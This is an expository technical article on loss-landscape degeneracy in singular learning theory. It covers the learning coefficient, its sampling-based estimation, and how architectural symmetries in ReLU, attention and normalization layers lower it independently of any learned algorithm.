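# Loss-landscape degeneracy that does not come from learned computation

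## What degeneracy is, how it is measured, and what it has been taken to show

Loss-landscape degeneracy is the existence of ways to change a neural network's weights that leave its loss unchanged, or that raise it more slowly than the square of the change. Practically every neural network has some. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures this degeneracy with a number called the learning coefficient. Some AI safety researchers hope to use this number, and finer measurements of the same kind, to work out which algorithm a network has learned. But much degeneracy comes from the network's design, from unused parts, or from inputs that never appear in the data, and would be there whatever algorithm the network had learned.

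### From weights to loss

A network with d weights is a point w in d-dimensional space. Each w fixes a function from inputs to predictions, usually in the form of a probability p(y|x,w) for each possible output y given the input x. The population loss is the average penalty over the true distribution of the data:

L(w) = −E[log p(y|x,w)]

We can't compute the population loss for a real task because we don't have the whole data distribution. Training instead uses the empirical loss L_n(w), which is the average loss over n examples.

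The weights determine a function, and the function and the data together determine a loss. Degeneracy can arise at either step. First, two settings of the weights may compute the same function. For example, a ReLU unit outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input on unchanged, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same. Second, two settings may compute different functions but have the same population loss, because the functions differ only on inputs that never occur.

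Classical statistics assumes that models are regular, meaning that different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the distribution responds to a small change in the parameters in each direction. A model that fails either condition is singular. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) call deep neural networks prime examples of singular models.

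In a regular model, the loss is shaped like a bowl around the best parameter. In a singular model, the bottom may be a flat valley or several valleys that cross. The simplest crossing is L = w1²w2², which is zero along both axes. Moving from the origin along either axis keeps the loss at zero, but changing both weights raises it. The mathematician Daniel Murfet discusses such points in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, and warns that "symmetry" is only a first approximation to what degeneracy is.

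### The volume law

Take a local minimum w* and a small ball around it in which no point has lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks, and the speed at which it shrinks shows how precisely the weights have to be set. Watanabe found the general form of the law, which Lau and colleagues adapted to the neighbourhood of a single parameter:

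V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive integer. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. When it is computed near one particular w*, as it is here, it is called the local learning coefficient (LLC). The learning coefficient for the whole parameter space is the smallest local value among the best parameters. The integer m is the multiplicity, and the logarithm drops out when m is 1. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so more of the neighbourhood is nearly optimal and the minimum is more degenerate. When m is 1, halving an already small tolerance adds about λ bits to the description of the weights.

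In a regular model the region of low loss is an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), where d is the number of parameters, so λ = d/2. On AXRP, Murfet gave the example of a model with ten parameters whose loss near the minimum is a sum of only eight squares, w1² + … + w8². The condition L < ε confines the first eight variables to a ball of radius √ε, with volume proportional to ε⁴, and leaves the other two free. So λ = 8/2 = 4, compared with 5 for a non-degenerate minimum, because each missing square lowers λ by 1/2.

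A minimum can also be degenerate without any free direction. If L = w⁴ in one variable, the minimum is a single point, but L < ε holds whenever |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Lau and colleagues use this effect to show that λ is relative to a model. Their example has one weight, f(x,w) = w⁸f1(x) + (1 − w⁸)f2(x), where f1 is a simple function such as the identity and f2 is a random lookup table. At w = 1, where the model computes the simple function, λ is 1/2. At w = 0, where it computes the table, λ is 1/16. This value is low because the researchers chose the exponent 8, not because the table is simple. They call the example contrived, since the weights of a real network behave more like source code than like a tuning knob between two ready-made functions. Still, it shows that λ measures how much information it takes to specify a solution within a given parameterization.

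### Two rules for calculating λ

Finding the exact value of λ generally requires resolving the singularity, which means changing coordinates until the loss becomes a single product of powers. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that such coordinates always exist, but finding them for a realistic network is infeasible. Two simple rules still cover many cases. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) contains proofs of both.

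The rule for products concerns a loss that is the square of a product of k distinct variables, L = (w1w2…wk)². At the origin λ = 1/2 and m = k. One can check k = 2 by hand. Write δ for √ε and look at the part of the unit square where w1w2 < δ. The strip with w1 < δ has area δ. To the right of it the region has height δ/w1, and the integral of that from δ to 1 is δ log(1/δ). The total is

√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

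whose leading term is ε^(1/2) times one power of the logarithm. Hence λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Further factors bring further powers of the logarithm and leave the exponent alone. Away from the origin, on one of the two axes, only one factor vanishes and m falls to 1, while λ is still 1/2. The crossing of the valleys is therefore visible in m and invisible in λ. If the powers are unequal, the highest one decides: w1²w2⁴ has λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

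The rule for sums applies when the loss splits into two parts with no variable in common, L(u,v) = L1(u) + L2(v). Then

λ = λ1 + λ2 and m = m1 + m2 − 1.

Lin derives this from the integral Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) dw, whose logarithm behaves like −λ log n + (m − 1) log log n for large n. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the integral factors into two, one for each set of variables, and the logarithms add. That adds the λ's, and it adds the quantities m − 1. (Anyone who looks up the original should know that Lin states the result for algebraic objects whose thresholds are twice the λ used here.)

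In Murfet's example, each of the eight squares has λ = 1/2 and m = 1, and the two unused variables contribute nothing, so the total is λ = 4 with m = 1. The loss (w1w2)² + (w3w4)² has λ = 1 and m = 3. In the same four-dimensional space, the loss w1² + w2², which leaves w3 and w4 free, also has λ = 1, but m = 1. The two losses are equally degenerate by λ alone, but the first has more near-optimal volume by a factor that grows like the square of log(1/ε).

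Adding the λ values of separate terms is not generally valid when the terms share variables. In the loss w1²w2² + w1²w3², each term has λ = 1/2, but both contain w1. Factoring the loss as w1²(w2² + w3²) shows that its λ is 1/2, whereas addition would have given 1. Paths in real networks share weights everywhere, which is one reason exact values of λ are so rare.

### Estimating λ by sampling

For a trained network researchers fall back on an estimate. With w0 for the trained weights, the estimator of Lau and colleagues is

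λ̂(w0) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w0)).

The expectation is over random weight settings w near w0, drawn with probability density proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w0|²). The first term in the exponent makes settings with low loss more probable, and the second, whose strength is γ, keeps the samples close to w0. β is an inverse temperature, usually set to 1/log n. The estimate is the average amount by which the loss at these samples exceeds the loss at w0, multiplied by nβ.

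A sum of squares shows why this gives the right number. If the tether is weak, samples along a direction where the loss is w² have density proportional to exp(−nβw²), a bell curve with mean square 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ shows that this direction adds 1/2 to the estimate. A direction where the loss is w⁴ adds 1/4, and a free direction adds nothing because moving along it doesn't change the loss. The estimate for the ten-parameter example is 4.

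The samples usually come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent on small batches of data with Gaussian noise added at every step. It is not settled how far the resulting estimates can be trusted. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) notes that the estimator is asymptotically unbiased under certain technical conditions if the samples are good, but that existing proofs that samplers of this type converge rely on assumptions that degenerate losses tend to violate. The evidence for the estimator's accuracy comes from experiments on deep linear networks, which are chains of matrix multiplications with no nonlinearity in between and for which exact values of λ are known. Lau and colleagues found close agreement with these values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. No exact values are known for language models, and Murfet said on AXRP that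 the absolute estimates there are most likely wrong and that he puts more trust in how the estimate changes during training.

Even a perfect estimate of λ would combine all directions into one number, and this limitation matters more here than estimation error. Each missing squared term in the loss lowers λ by 1/2, whether it is missing because of how the network solves its task or because a weight has no effect on the output.

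### Why Bayesian learning favours low λ

The learning coefficient would be a curiosity of geometry if it did not also govern which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. Such a learner starts from a prior distribution over weights and reweights every w by exp(−nL_n(w)), so that settings which predict the data badly lose probability. The total weight that ends up in a neighbourhood of w* is an integral, Z_n, and Watanabe's theory gives its size:

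−log Z_n = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term.

For two solutions A and B, the logarithm of the odds in favour of A is therefore, to leading order,

n(L_n(B) − L_n(A)) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n.

When two solutions have equal loss, the first part vanishes and the one with the lower λ is more probable. Intuitively, this follows from the volume law. After n examples, the data have not ruled out weights whose excess loss is below roughly 1/n, and the volume of such weights around a solution is roughly n^(−λ). With a million examples, a difference of 1 in λ gives odds of about a million to one in favor of the solution with the lower λ, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

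If A has a lower λ but a higher loss, the two parts favour different solutions. When its λ is lower by 10 and there are ten thousand examples, A is still favoured if its loss is higher by less than about 0.009 per example. With a million examples, that limit falls to about 0.00014. A Bayesian learner can therefore favour a simple, slightly wrong solution at first and abandon it as the data accumulate. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a danger for AI alignment, because the simple solution may not be the one the designers intended.

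Large networks are trained by gradient descent, though, not by Bayesian updating. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) calls the idea that gradient descent reaches the solutions that the Bayesian posterior favors "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". The formula also ignores where degeneracy comes from, so having many useless weights raises a solution's posterior probability just as an economical algorithm would.

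### The correspondence claim

The idea that degeneracy carries information about what a model has learned goes back to Watanabe. The essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* quotes his statement that knowledge to be discovered "corresponds to singularities in general". Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote another passage, in which he writes that checking the parameter of a singular model cannot show whether learning has followed the designer's intention, because the role of a parameter is not unique. The two remarks are consistent, because if many settings of the weights do the same thing, the value of any one weight means little, and the shape of the set those settings form might mean more.

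Timaeus, an AI safety research organization founded in October 2023, built a research programme on this. Its "S4 correspondence" links structure in the training data, the loss landscape, the learning process and the algorithm the trained model runs. In the most ambitious case, its researchers expected to read features such as control flow and error correction directly from the landscape's geometry. In 2026, Timaeus researchers, including Murfet, joined members of the Alignment Team at the UK AI Security Institute to found a larger nonprofit, Resolution.

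The claim that internal structure corresponds to loss geometry (the correspondence claim) can mean at least three things. We should distinguish them because evidence against one may not count against the others.

**Reading A** is that every learned structure leaves a trace in the geometry. Wang and Murfet assert this of circuits, the groups of weights that carry out a particular computation in a network. When parts of an algorithm depend on one another, a change in one can make up for a change in another, and this affects how the loss responds to small perturbations. The most exact support comes from outside neural networks. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) takes the code of a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a finite table of instructions, and lets a universal machine misread each entry of the code with some small probability. The error probabilities form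 a continuous parameter space with a loss on it. For each entry i, the influence function g_i(x) is the number of ways in which errors confined to that entry can spoil the output on input x. Up to a factor of two, the averages E[g_i(x)g_j(x)] are the second derivatives of a polynomial that shares the relevant geometry of the loss. The minimum is non-degenerate exactly when the influence functions are linearly independent, that is, when every entry of the code affects the computation in its own way. If a machine corrects its own errors as it runs, many of the low-order terms vanish, which puts an upper bound on λ.

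The theorem establishes a link between programs and geometry, but Murfet and Troiani acknowledge that they built the setting so that the link would exist. If the universal machine instead recognizes part of a program and looks up the answer, that part's structure disappears from the geometry. They expect no deep relation between programs and geometry for a generic way of making programs continuous. They present it as a hypothesis that neural networks resemble the favourable case. A pair of networks that run different algorithms but have the same geometry would refute Reading A.

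**Reading B**, the converse of Reading A, holds that every degeneracy reflects learned structure. It is much harder to believe. In the Turing machine setting, Murfet and Troiani ask whether everything in the geometry is computationally meaningful. Formally the answer is yes, since each coefficient in the expansion of their polynomial counts patterns of errors, but they consider that answer too strong. In their formula, influence functions can be dependent because two entries of the code work together, which is a fact about the algorithm, or because one entry is never read and its influence function is zero, which is a fact about leftover code. Murfet also told AXRP that the symmetries shared by every network of a given design are "boring", and that the interesting degeneracy is the kind that differs between solutions. A single degeneracy with no learned origin is enough to refute Reading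 B, and theorems establish many. Few people would defend Reading B if asked, but anyone who takes a low LLC by itself as the sign of a simple algorithm is assuming it.

**Reading C is that differences in λ between solutions or checkpoints track differences in algorithm.** Most experiments depend on this reading. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet reweighted the data to raise the LLC of one solution relative to the other, and this shifted the proportion of trained networks that used each. The evidence from language models is looser. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that estimated LLCs change at the same points in training as identifiable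 developmental events, but that researchers have matched the two mostly after the fact and have not yet predicted a transition in advance.

Degeneracy from other sources contradicts reading B. It is compatible with reading A, but it may hide the trace that A predicts behind a much larger signal. Its effect on reading C depends on whether it stays constant. If the architecture contributes the same amount to λ at two solutions, that amount cancels when one λ is subtracted from the other. But if a unit that only duplicated what other units did stops responding between two checkpoints, and this removes two squared terms from the loss, λ falls by 1 although the algorithm has not changed. Constructed examples have already led to a dispute over how much of the claim holds.

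Several known features of neural networks could produce degeneracy that does not come from learned computation. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists symmetries, redundant parameterization and scaling invariances. Normalization layers rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size, so the output does not depend on the scale of some weights. Hidden units can be dead, disconnected or copies of one another. A network can also have more capacity than its task requires, in which case its loss landscape contains the critical points of every narrower network. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls this an embedding principle. Some weights may never affect the output on the inputs the network receives, even if the architecture would allow them to.

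## Theorems on symmetries built into the architecture

Symmetries are the easiest source of degeneracy to count, because anyone can derive them from a network's design before training starts. A generic symmetry is a change of weights that leaves the computed function the same at every parameter setting and on every input. It is present at random initialization as well as at the end of training, so the degeneracy it causes is not evidence of anything learned. Interpreting λ requires knowing how much this degeneracy contributes to it and whether that contribution is equal at the solutions being compared.

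### Discrete symmetries

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetries. Some are discrete, meaning that they map the weights to a separate setting without providing a path between the two. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output. With the activation function tanh, which satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the output also stays the same if the sign of every weight and bias going into a unit and of every weight coming out is reversed. A layer of three tanh units therefore has 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent settings.

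These copies don't affect λ, because the local learning coefficient concerns the neighbourhood of a single copy. Counting all 48 multiplies the near-optimal volume by 48, which changes the constant c in the volume law but not the exponent. In Watanabe's formula for the Bayesian posterior, the copies lower −log Z_n by log 48, about 3.9, regardless of the number of examples n, while the term λ log n grows with n. The exception is a point where copies coincide, for instance because two units have identical weights and swapping them changes nothing. The duplication causes extra degeneracy at such points.

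### Continuous symmetries

A continuous symmetry moves the weights along a curve or surface on which the function stays the same. The right-hand column of the table gives the number of independent directions of movement.

| Part of the network | Change that leaves the function the same | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit | multiply incoming weights and bias by α > 0, divide outgoing weights by α | 1 |
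| Unit that raises its input to the power k | multiply incoming weights by α, divide outgoing weights by α^k | 1 |
| Two linear maps in a row, with h numbers passing between them | multiply the first by an invertible h × h matrix and the second by its inverse | h² |
| Softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) after a linear map with n inputs | add the same vector to the weights of every output | n |
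| Query and key matrices of an attention head of size h | insert an invertible h × h matrix and its inverse | h² |
| Value and output matrices of an attention head of size h | insert an invertible h × h matrix and its inverse | h² |

Normalization layers add scale invariances of their own.

A network's built-in symmetries depend heavily on its activation function. Zhao and colleagues report theorems that, under known conditions, a tanh network has no symmetries beyond swaps and sign flips. *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (2026) extends this to a wide class of smooth, non-polynomial activations, for which a typical active unit has no continuous symmetry. Polynomial activations mostly behave the same way. In *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2026) proved that for almost every polynomial activation of high enough degree, almost every function a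 fully connected network can compute comes from only finitely many weight settings. ReLU and pure powers are exceptions because they turn a rescaled input into a rescaled output.

Transformers have large continuous symmetries whatever their activation function, because attention multiplies weight matrices together. An attention head maps the embedding x of each position in the text to a short query vector W_Q x and a short key vector W_K x. The inner product of one position's query with another's key determines how strongly the first draws on the second. This inner product depends on the weights only through W_KᵀW_Q, so it stays the same if W_Q is replaced by SW_Q and W_K by (S⁻¹)ᵀW_K, for any invertible matrix S. The value and output matrices, which determine what information passes between positions, also occur only as a product, so they have the same kind of symmetry. Tran, Bui and colleagues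 (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, restate an earlier theorem that an attention layer has no symmetries other than these and reordering its heads, provided that all the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product.

An attention layer with 768-dimensional embeddings and 12 heads of size 64 has 4 × 768² = 2,359,296 weights, ignoring biases. Each head has 2 × 64² = 8,192 symmetry directions, so the layer has 98,304, or 1/24 of the number of weights. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that the share is generally 1/(2H) for H heads. Biases add a little more symmetry. For example, the key bias shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, which softmax cancels.

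Later changes to the transformer have removed many of these directions, although their designers had other goals. Rotary position encoding, now standard in language models, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. This rotation sits between the query and key matrices, so S still cancels only if it commutes with every rotation. Tran and colleagues proved that the matrices that do so amount to h/2 nonzero complex numbers, each of which rotates and stretches one plane. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the same group and gives its dimension as h rather than h². The example layer drops from 98,304 symmetry directions to 12 × (64 + 4,096) = 49,920. Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key and one value matrix, reduces the number again. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points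 out that every query matrix in a group has to be rescaled to match the shared key matrix, so there is one factor per group instead of one per head. The same holds for the other symmetries, so using four groups instead of twelve separate heads would leave 16,640 directions.

Nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a whole transformer. Tran and colleagues know of no work that characterizes the symmetries across all the layers of a deep model, and they mention one symmetry that a layer-by-layer count misses. In networks that use RMSNorm, a common kind of normalization, rotating the entire embedding space leaves the network's output unchanged if all the matrices that read from it and write to it rotate too. For 768-dimensional embeddings, these rotations form a family of 768 × 767/2 = 294,528 dimensions.

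Symmetries make at most about a tenth of the weights in a typical attention layer redundant. This suggests a more modest role than Zhao and colleagues describe when they write that symmetries explain a significant portion of the redundancy in modern networks. Morrow compares the figure with experiments on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which found that 10–20% of a network's weights can be enough for similar accuracy. Symmetries preserve the network's function exactly, so the two figures don't measure the same thing, but the gap is wide enough that most of the redundancy probably has some other source.

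### Why a symmetry of g dimensions lowers λ by g/2

Suppose a model has D parameters and a symmetry of dimension g acts freely near a solution, meaning that every transformation except the identity moves the weights. The settings equivalent to the solution then form a smooth g-dimensional surface through it, called its orbit. Near the solution, we can choose new coordinates so that g of them run along the orbits and the other D − g run across them.

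The loss is constant along each orbit, so it depends only on the D − g coordinates that run across. By the rule for sums, the coordinates along the orbit add nothing to λ and leave the multiplicity m alone. The change of coordinates does no harm either, since it stretches small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. If the loss curves upward in every remaining direction, then

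λ = (D − g)/2,

which is g/2 below the value D/2 for a regular model. If the loss has further flat or nearly flat directions, λ is lower still. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about local analysis in general: the orbit directions don't change the function, so the proper object of study is a space in which each orbit counts as one point.

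As an example, take a ReLU network with 2 inputs, 3 hidden units and 1 output. Each hidden unit has two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, and the output has a bias of its own, which makes 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 parameters. Let w be the list of a unit's two incoming weights and its bias, and let q be its outgoing weight. As long as q isn't zero, we can describe the unit by log|q| and the three products |q|w. Rescaling the unit shifts log|q| and leaves the products as they are. The network's output depends only on the products, the output bias and the sign of each q, and the signs can't change in a small enough neighbourhood. That leaves 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 numbers that affect the function, so

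λ = (13 − 3)/2 = 5.

This is the exact value under squared loss if the network fits its target perfectly, the three units switch on along three different lines in the input plane, and the data cover the whole plane. With tanh in place of ReLU, the same 13 parameters have no continuous symmetry, and λ at a solution without other degeneracy is 6.5.

The rule assumes that the symmetry acts freely. Without the activation function and the biases, this network is a 1 × 3 matrix times a 3 × 2 matrix, with nine weights in total. It computes a linear function with two coefficients, and λ is 1 for any nonzero target. The invertible 3 × 3 matrices that can be inserted between the two weight matrices also have nine dimensions, so applying the rule without checking this condition would give λ = 0. At a typical solution, a two-dimensional family of the inserted matrices leaves the weights unchanged, so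 the orbit has only seven dimensions. The correct amount to subtract is half the dimension of the orbit, which gives (9 − 7)/2 = 1. For a query-key pair, the orbit has the full h² dimensions whenever at least one of the two matrices has rank h.

For ReLU networks with several layers, Zhao and colleagues describe "hidden" symmetries that are neither swaps nor rescalings and exist only at some parameter settings. They also report work by Grigsby and colleagues showing that two settings that compute the same function can differ in the number of independent directions in which small weight changes alter that function. For some shapes of network, including those whose layers never get wider, a set of parameters with positive volume has no hidden symmetries. At settings with hidden symmetries, the g/2 from rescaling is only part of the total.

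### Graziani's theorem on polynomial networks

The most exact results about λ and symmetry concern networks without biases in which every hidden unit raises its input to a fixed power. Their outputs are polynomials in the inputs, so mathematicians can apply algebraic geometry. The built-in continuous symmetries are the rescalings, one per hidden unit. Let d = D − g, where D is the number of parameters and g is the dimension of the symmetries.

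Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, calls a setting of the weights full if every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows, every hidden unit has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, and no two units in a layer have proportional incoming weights. At full settings the symmetries act freely, meaning that every combination of swaps and rescalings except the identity changes the weights. The proof goes layer by layer. A combination that leaves the weights unchanged cannot swap units in the first layer, because no two have proportional incoming weights, and it cannot rescale any, because none has incoming weights that are all zero. The same reasoning then applies to the second layer, and so on.

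A full setting is "good" if small changes of the weights can move the computed polynomial in d independent directions, the most that the symmetries allow. Graziani (2026) proved in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* that if every real setting that computes a given polynomial is good, then

λ = d/2 and m = 1.

Near a good setting, suitable coordinates turn the map from weights to polynomials into one that keeps d coordinates and drops the rest, so the loss behaves like a sum of d squares. (The loss here is the squared distance between polynomials, and the distribution of inputs plays no part.)

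At a full setting where the number of independent directions falls to r, with r < d, Graziani proved that

λ ≤ (d + r)/4.

Simple cases suggest this bound. The r directions that change the polynomial at first order each add 1/2 to λ. In the other d − r directions, the polynomial changes at second order or later, so the loss grows like a fourth power or more slowly, and each direction adds at most 1/4. The total is at most r/2 + (d − r)/4 = (d + r)/4. If d is 8 and r falls from 8 to 7, λ falls from 4 to at most 3.75.

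Together the two results show which singularities of the set of functions affect λ. The polynomials that a network can compute form a surface-like set that may have singularities such as sharp points and self-crossings. In every case mathematicians had previously worked out, the singular points were functions that a smaller network could also compute, but Graziani found some that no smaller network can compute. The simplest example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two squaring units each, and two outputs. It has 12 weights and 4 rescalings, so d = 8. The target outputs are (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)².

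One solution has x² and y² in its first hidden layer. Its second layer squares their sum and difference, and the output layer passes the results on. Another solution has (x + y)² and (x − y)² in its first hidden layer. Its second layer squares half their sum, which is x² + y², and half their difference, which is 2xy. The output layer then computes the second output by subtraction, because (x² + y²)² − (2xy)² = (x² − y²)². No swap or rescaling turns one network into the other. Up to symmetry there are exactly three solutions, all of them good, and the third needs complex weights. Each solution can reach its own eight-dimensional sheet of nearby polynomials, and the sheets cross at the target.

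So λ = 4 and m = 1 here, as for a typical polynomial. The crossing doesn't change these values because the volume law applies to the neighbourhood of one setting of the weights, and only one sheet passes through that neighbourhood.

The two real solutions matter for the correspondence claim because they compute the same outputs from different intermediate quantities, yet have equal λ and equal m. Graziani also observes that no invariant that depends only on the map near a single good setting distinguishes such a point from an ordinary one. Reading A, on which every learned structure leaves a trace in the geometry, can hold here only if "geometry" includes quantities that depend on the actual weight coordinates, such as the curvature in particular directions or an LLC computed while only some weights vary. Under Reading C, differences in λ track differences in algorithm, but these two solutions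 differ in computation and have the same λ.

The theorem's scope is narrow, however, because applying it requires knowing that all the solutions are good. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that, when the power is very high, the number of independent directions drops only where some hidden unit is inactive or redundant. With three weight matrices and a width of 10 throughout, the proof requires a power above 9 × 90² = 72,900. No one trains networks with such high powers, but the true threshold may be far lower. ReLU networks and transformers have no comparable theorem, only the general argument for g/2 wherever the action is free.

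### When the offset cancels

Let A and B be two solutions of the same architecture, and suppose that the symmetries act freely at both. At each solution, λ is (D − g)/2 minus the contribution of any further degeneracy. The first term is the same for both, so λ_A − λ_B depends only on the further degeneracy. In the 13-parameter ReLU network, the rescalings lower λ by 1.5 at both solutions, so their effect cancels in the comparison. This is the usual situation for two checkpoints of one training run, so generic symmetries threaten Reading C less than their size suggests.

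The offset doesn't cancel between different architectures. The ReLU and tanh versions of the small network differ by 1.5 in λ, a difference calculated without reference to what they have learned. In a Bayesian comparison at equal loss with a million examples, this favours the ReLU network by a factor of about a billion, before constant factors, but it isn't information about an algorithm. In the attention layer with 768-dimensional embeddings, adding rotary encoding raises the highest possible λ by 24,192, and going from 6 heads to 12 raises it by 49,152. Neither change alters the number of weights. Comparing raw LLCs across transformer designs would require correcting for these differences first, and the correction is uncertain without a complete list of symmetries.

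The offset can also depend on details that hardly affect the network's behaviour. For a network whose units raise their input to a high power, the theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues implies that adding almost any tiny lower-order terms to the activation function destroys the rescaling symmetry and raises λ at a typical function from (D − g)/2 to D/2. λ jumps because it describes the limit of vanishing tolerance, where even a tiny slope along the old orbit matters. An estimate from a finite number of examples would still be close to the old value.

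Within one architecture, the cancellation fails when weights are zero. Graziani gives a model with one input, one hidden unit and one output that computes b·aᵏxᵏ, where a is the incoming weight, b is the outgoing weight and k is at least 2 (Graziani writes r for k). The rescaling turns a into αa and b into b/αᵏ. If the target is a nonzero multiple of xᵏ, both weights are nonzero at every solution, so the orbit is a curve and λ = (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2.

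Now let the target be the zero function. The loss is proportional to b²a²ᵏ, which vanishes when either weight is zero. At a = b = 0, rescaling leaves both weights unchanged, so the orbit is a single point and the symmetry gives no free direction. The rule for products with unequal powers still gives λ = 1/(2k), which is 1/4 for a squaring unit and 1/20 for a tenth power. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract the same symmetry offset at this solution and at one with nonzero weights.

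The orbit is only part of the explanation, however. Where a = 0 and b is nonzero, rescaling still moves b along a line, and λ is again 1/(2k). This value is low because the power function is flat at zero, so small changes in a barely affect the output. Where b = 0 and a is nonzero, the network computes the same zero function, but λ is 1/2. The three kinds of solution to this trivial task thus have two different values of λ, depending on which weights are zero.

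The drop in λ can't be seen from the set of functions, because the multiples of xᵏ form a straight line that is as smooth at zero as anywhere else. In the network with the crossing sheets, λ stayed the same at a singular function, while here it drops at a smooth one. A unit with vanishing weights can lower λ for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task, and two solutions with different numbers of such units will differ in λ even if the rest of the network is identical.

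## Rescaling and normalization: exact invariance and estimates that lack it

When we scale up a ReLU unit's incoming weights, we must scale down its outgoing weights to keep the network's function unchanged. Weights that feed into a normalization layer need no such compensation, because the layer cancels the change of scale. The exact λ correctly accounts for this freedom to rescale, but estimates of λ can be wrong because of it. Sharpness, an older measure of loss geometry, had the same problem.

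### Scale directions in normalized layers

Batch normalization normalizes each unit separately. Let w be the unit's incoming weights and X a batch of inputs, so that the unit's raw values are Xw. The layer subtracts the mean of these values over the batch, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and shift. If we multiply w by a positive constant α, the raw values, their mean and their standard deviation are all multiplied by α, which cancels in the division. The loss is therefore constant along the ray from the origin through w.

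Layer normalization (LayerNorm) instead takes the mean and standard deviation over all the units in a layer, separately for each input. Van Laarhoven (2017) points out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that the factor α then cancels only if it multiplies the whole weight matrix. RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting a mean, has the same single scale direction. LayerNorm's mean subtraction also allows the same vector to be added to every unit's incoming weights without changing the layer's output, because this shifts all the raw values equally and the subtraction removes the shift.

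The table counts these directions for a matrix with n inputs, m units and no biases. Each direction lowers λ by 1/2.

| Normalization after the matrix | Scale directions | Shift directions | Reduction in λ for n = m = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | m | 0 | 256 |
| LayerNorm | 1 | n | 256.5 |
| RMSNorm | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

These are small amounts for a matrix of 262,144 weights, whose λ could be as high as 131,072. Biases before the normalization add m free directions under batch normalization and one under LayerNorm. In many transformers, the normalization layers read from the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. All the matrices that write to this sum, including the embedding, must then be rescaled together, so the whole network has one scale direction instead of one per matrix, and its λ falls by 1/2.

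The normalized output is defined only where the weights are nonzero, so the scalings act freely there. This offset therefore also cancels in comparisons between solutions of the same architecture.

Real implementations weaken the invariance in two ways. After training, batch normalization uses stored values of the mean and standard deviation. Scaling w then changes the output, so a sampler that runs the network in this mode explores a different loss. Most implementations also add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. In LayerNorm and RMSNorm, this constant gives the loss a very slight slope in the scale direction, which can restore the missing 1/2 in the exact λ, although the effect is too small to show up in any practical estimate.

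### How weight decay sets the scale

Moving the weights along the ray doesn't change the loss, but it does change how training proceeds. Van Laarhoven showed that multiplying the weights by α divides the gradient by α. The step is then smaller and the weight vector is longer, so a step with learning rate η changes the direction of w as much as a step with learning rate η/‖w‖² would change the direction of a vector of length 1. The quantity η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate.

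The gradient is at right angles to w, so by Pythagoras every gradient step makes w longer. Weight decay shortens w by multiplying it by a number slightly below 1 at each step. For decay strength κ, the two effects balance when ‖w‖ is proportional to (η/κ)^(1/4), and the effective learning rate is then proportional to √(ηκ). (Van Laarhoven's paper has η/κ under this root, but its formulas give the product.) Making the decay 16 times stronger halves the length and quadruples the effective learning rate.

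Practitioners had used weight decay to keep the learned function simple. In a normalized layer it can't do that directly, because shorter weights compute the same function. Van Laarhoven tested the theory on a batch-normalized network with four convolutional layers, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Test error was roughly constant across combinations of η and κ that gave the same effective learning rate. Resetting the weights to length 1 after each step removed almost all of κ's influence. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that in a larger image network trained without weight decay, the weights grew enough to cut the effective learning rate tenfold over the first 50 epochs, which corresponds to weights about 3.2 times as long. With weight decay, the rate stayed roughly constant within each stage of training.

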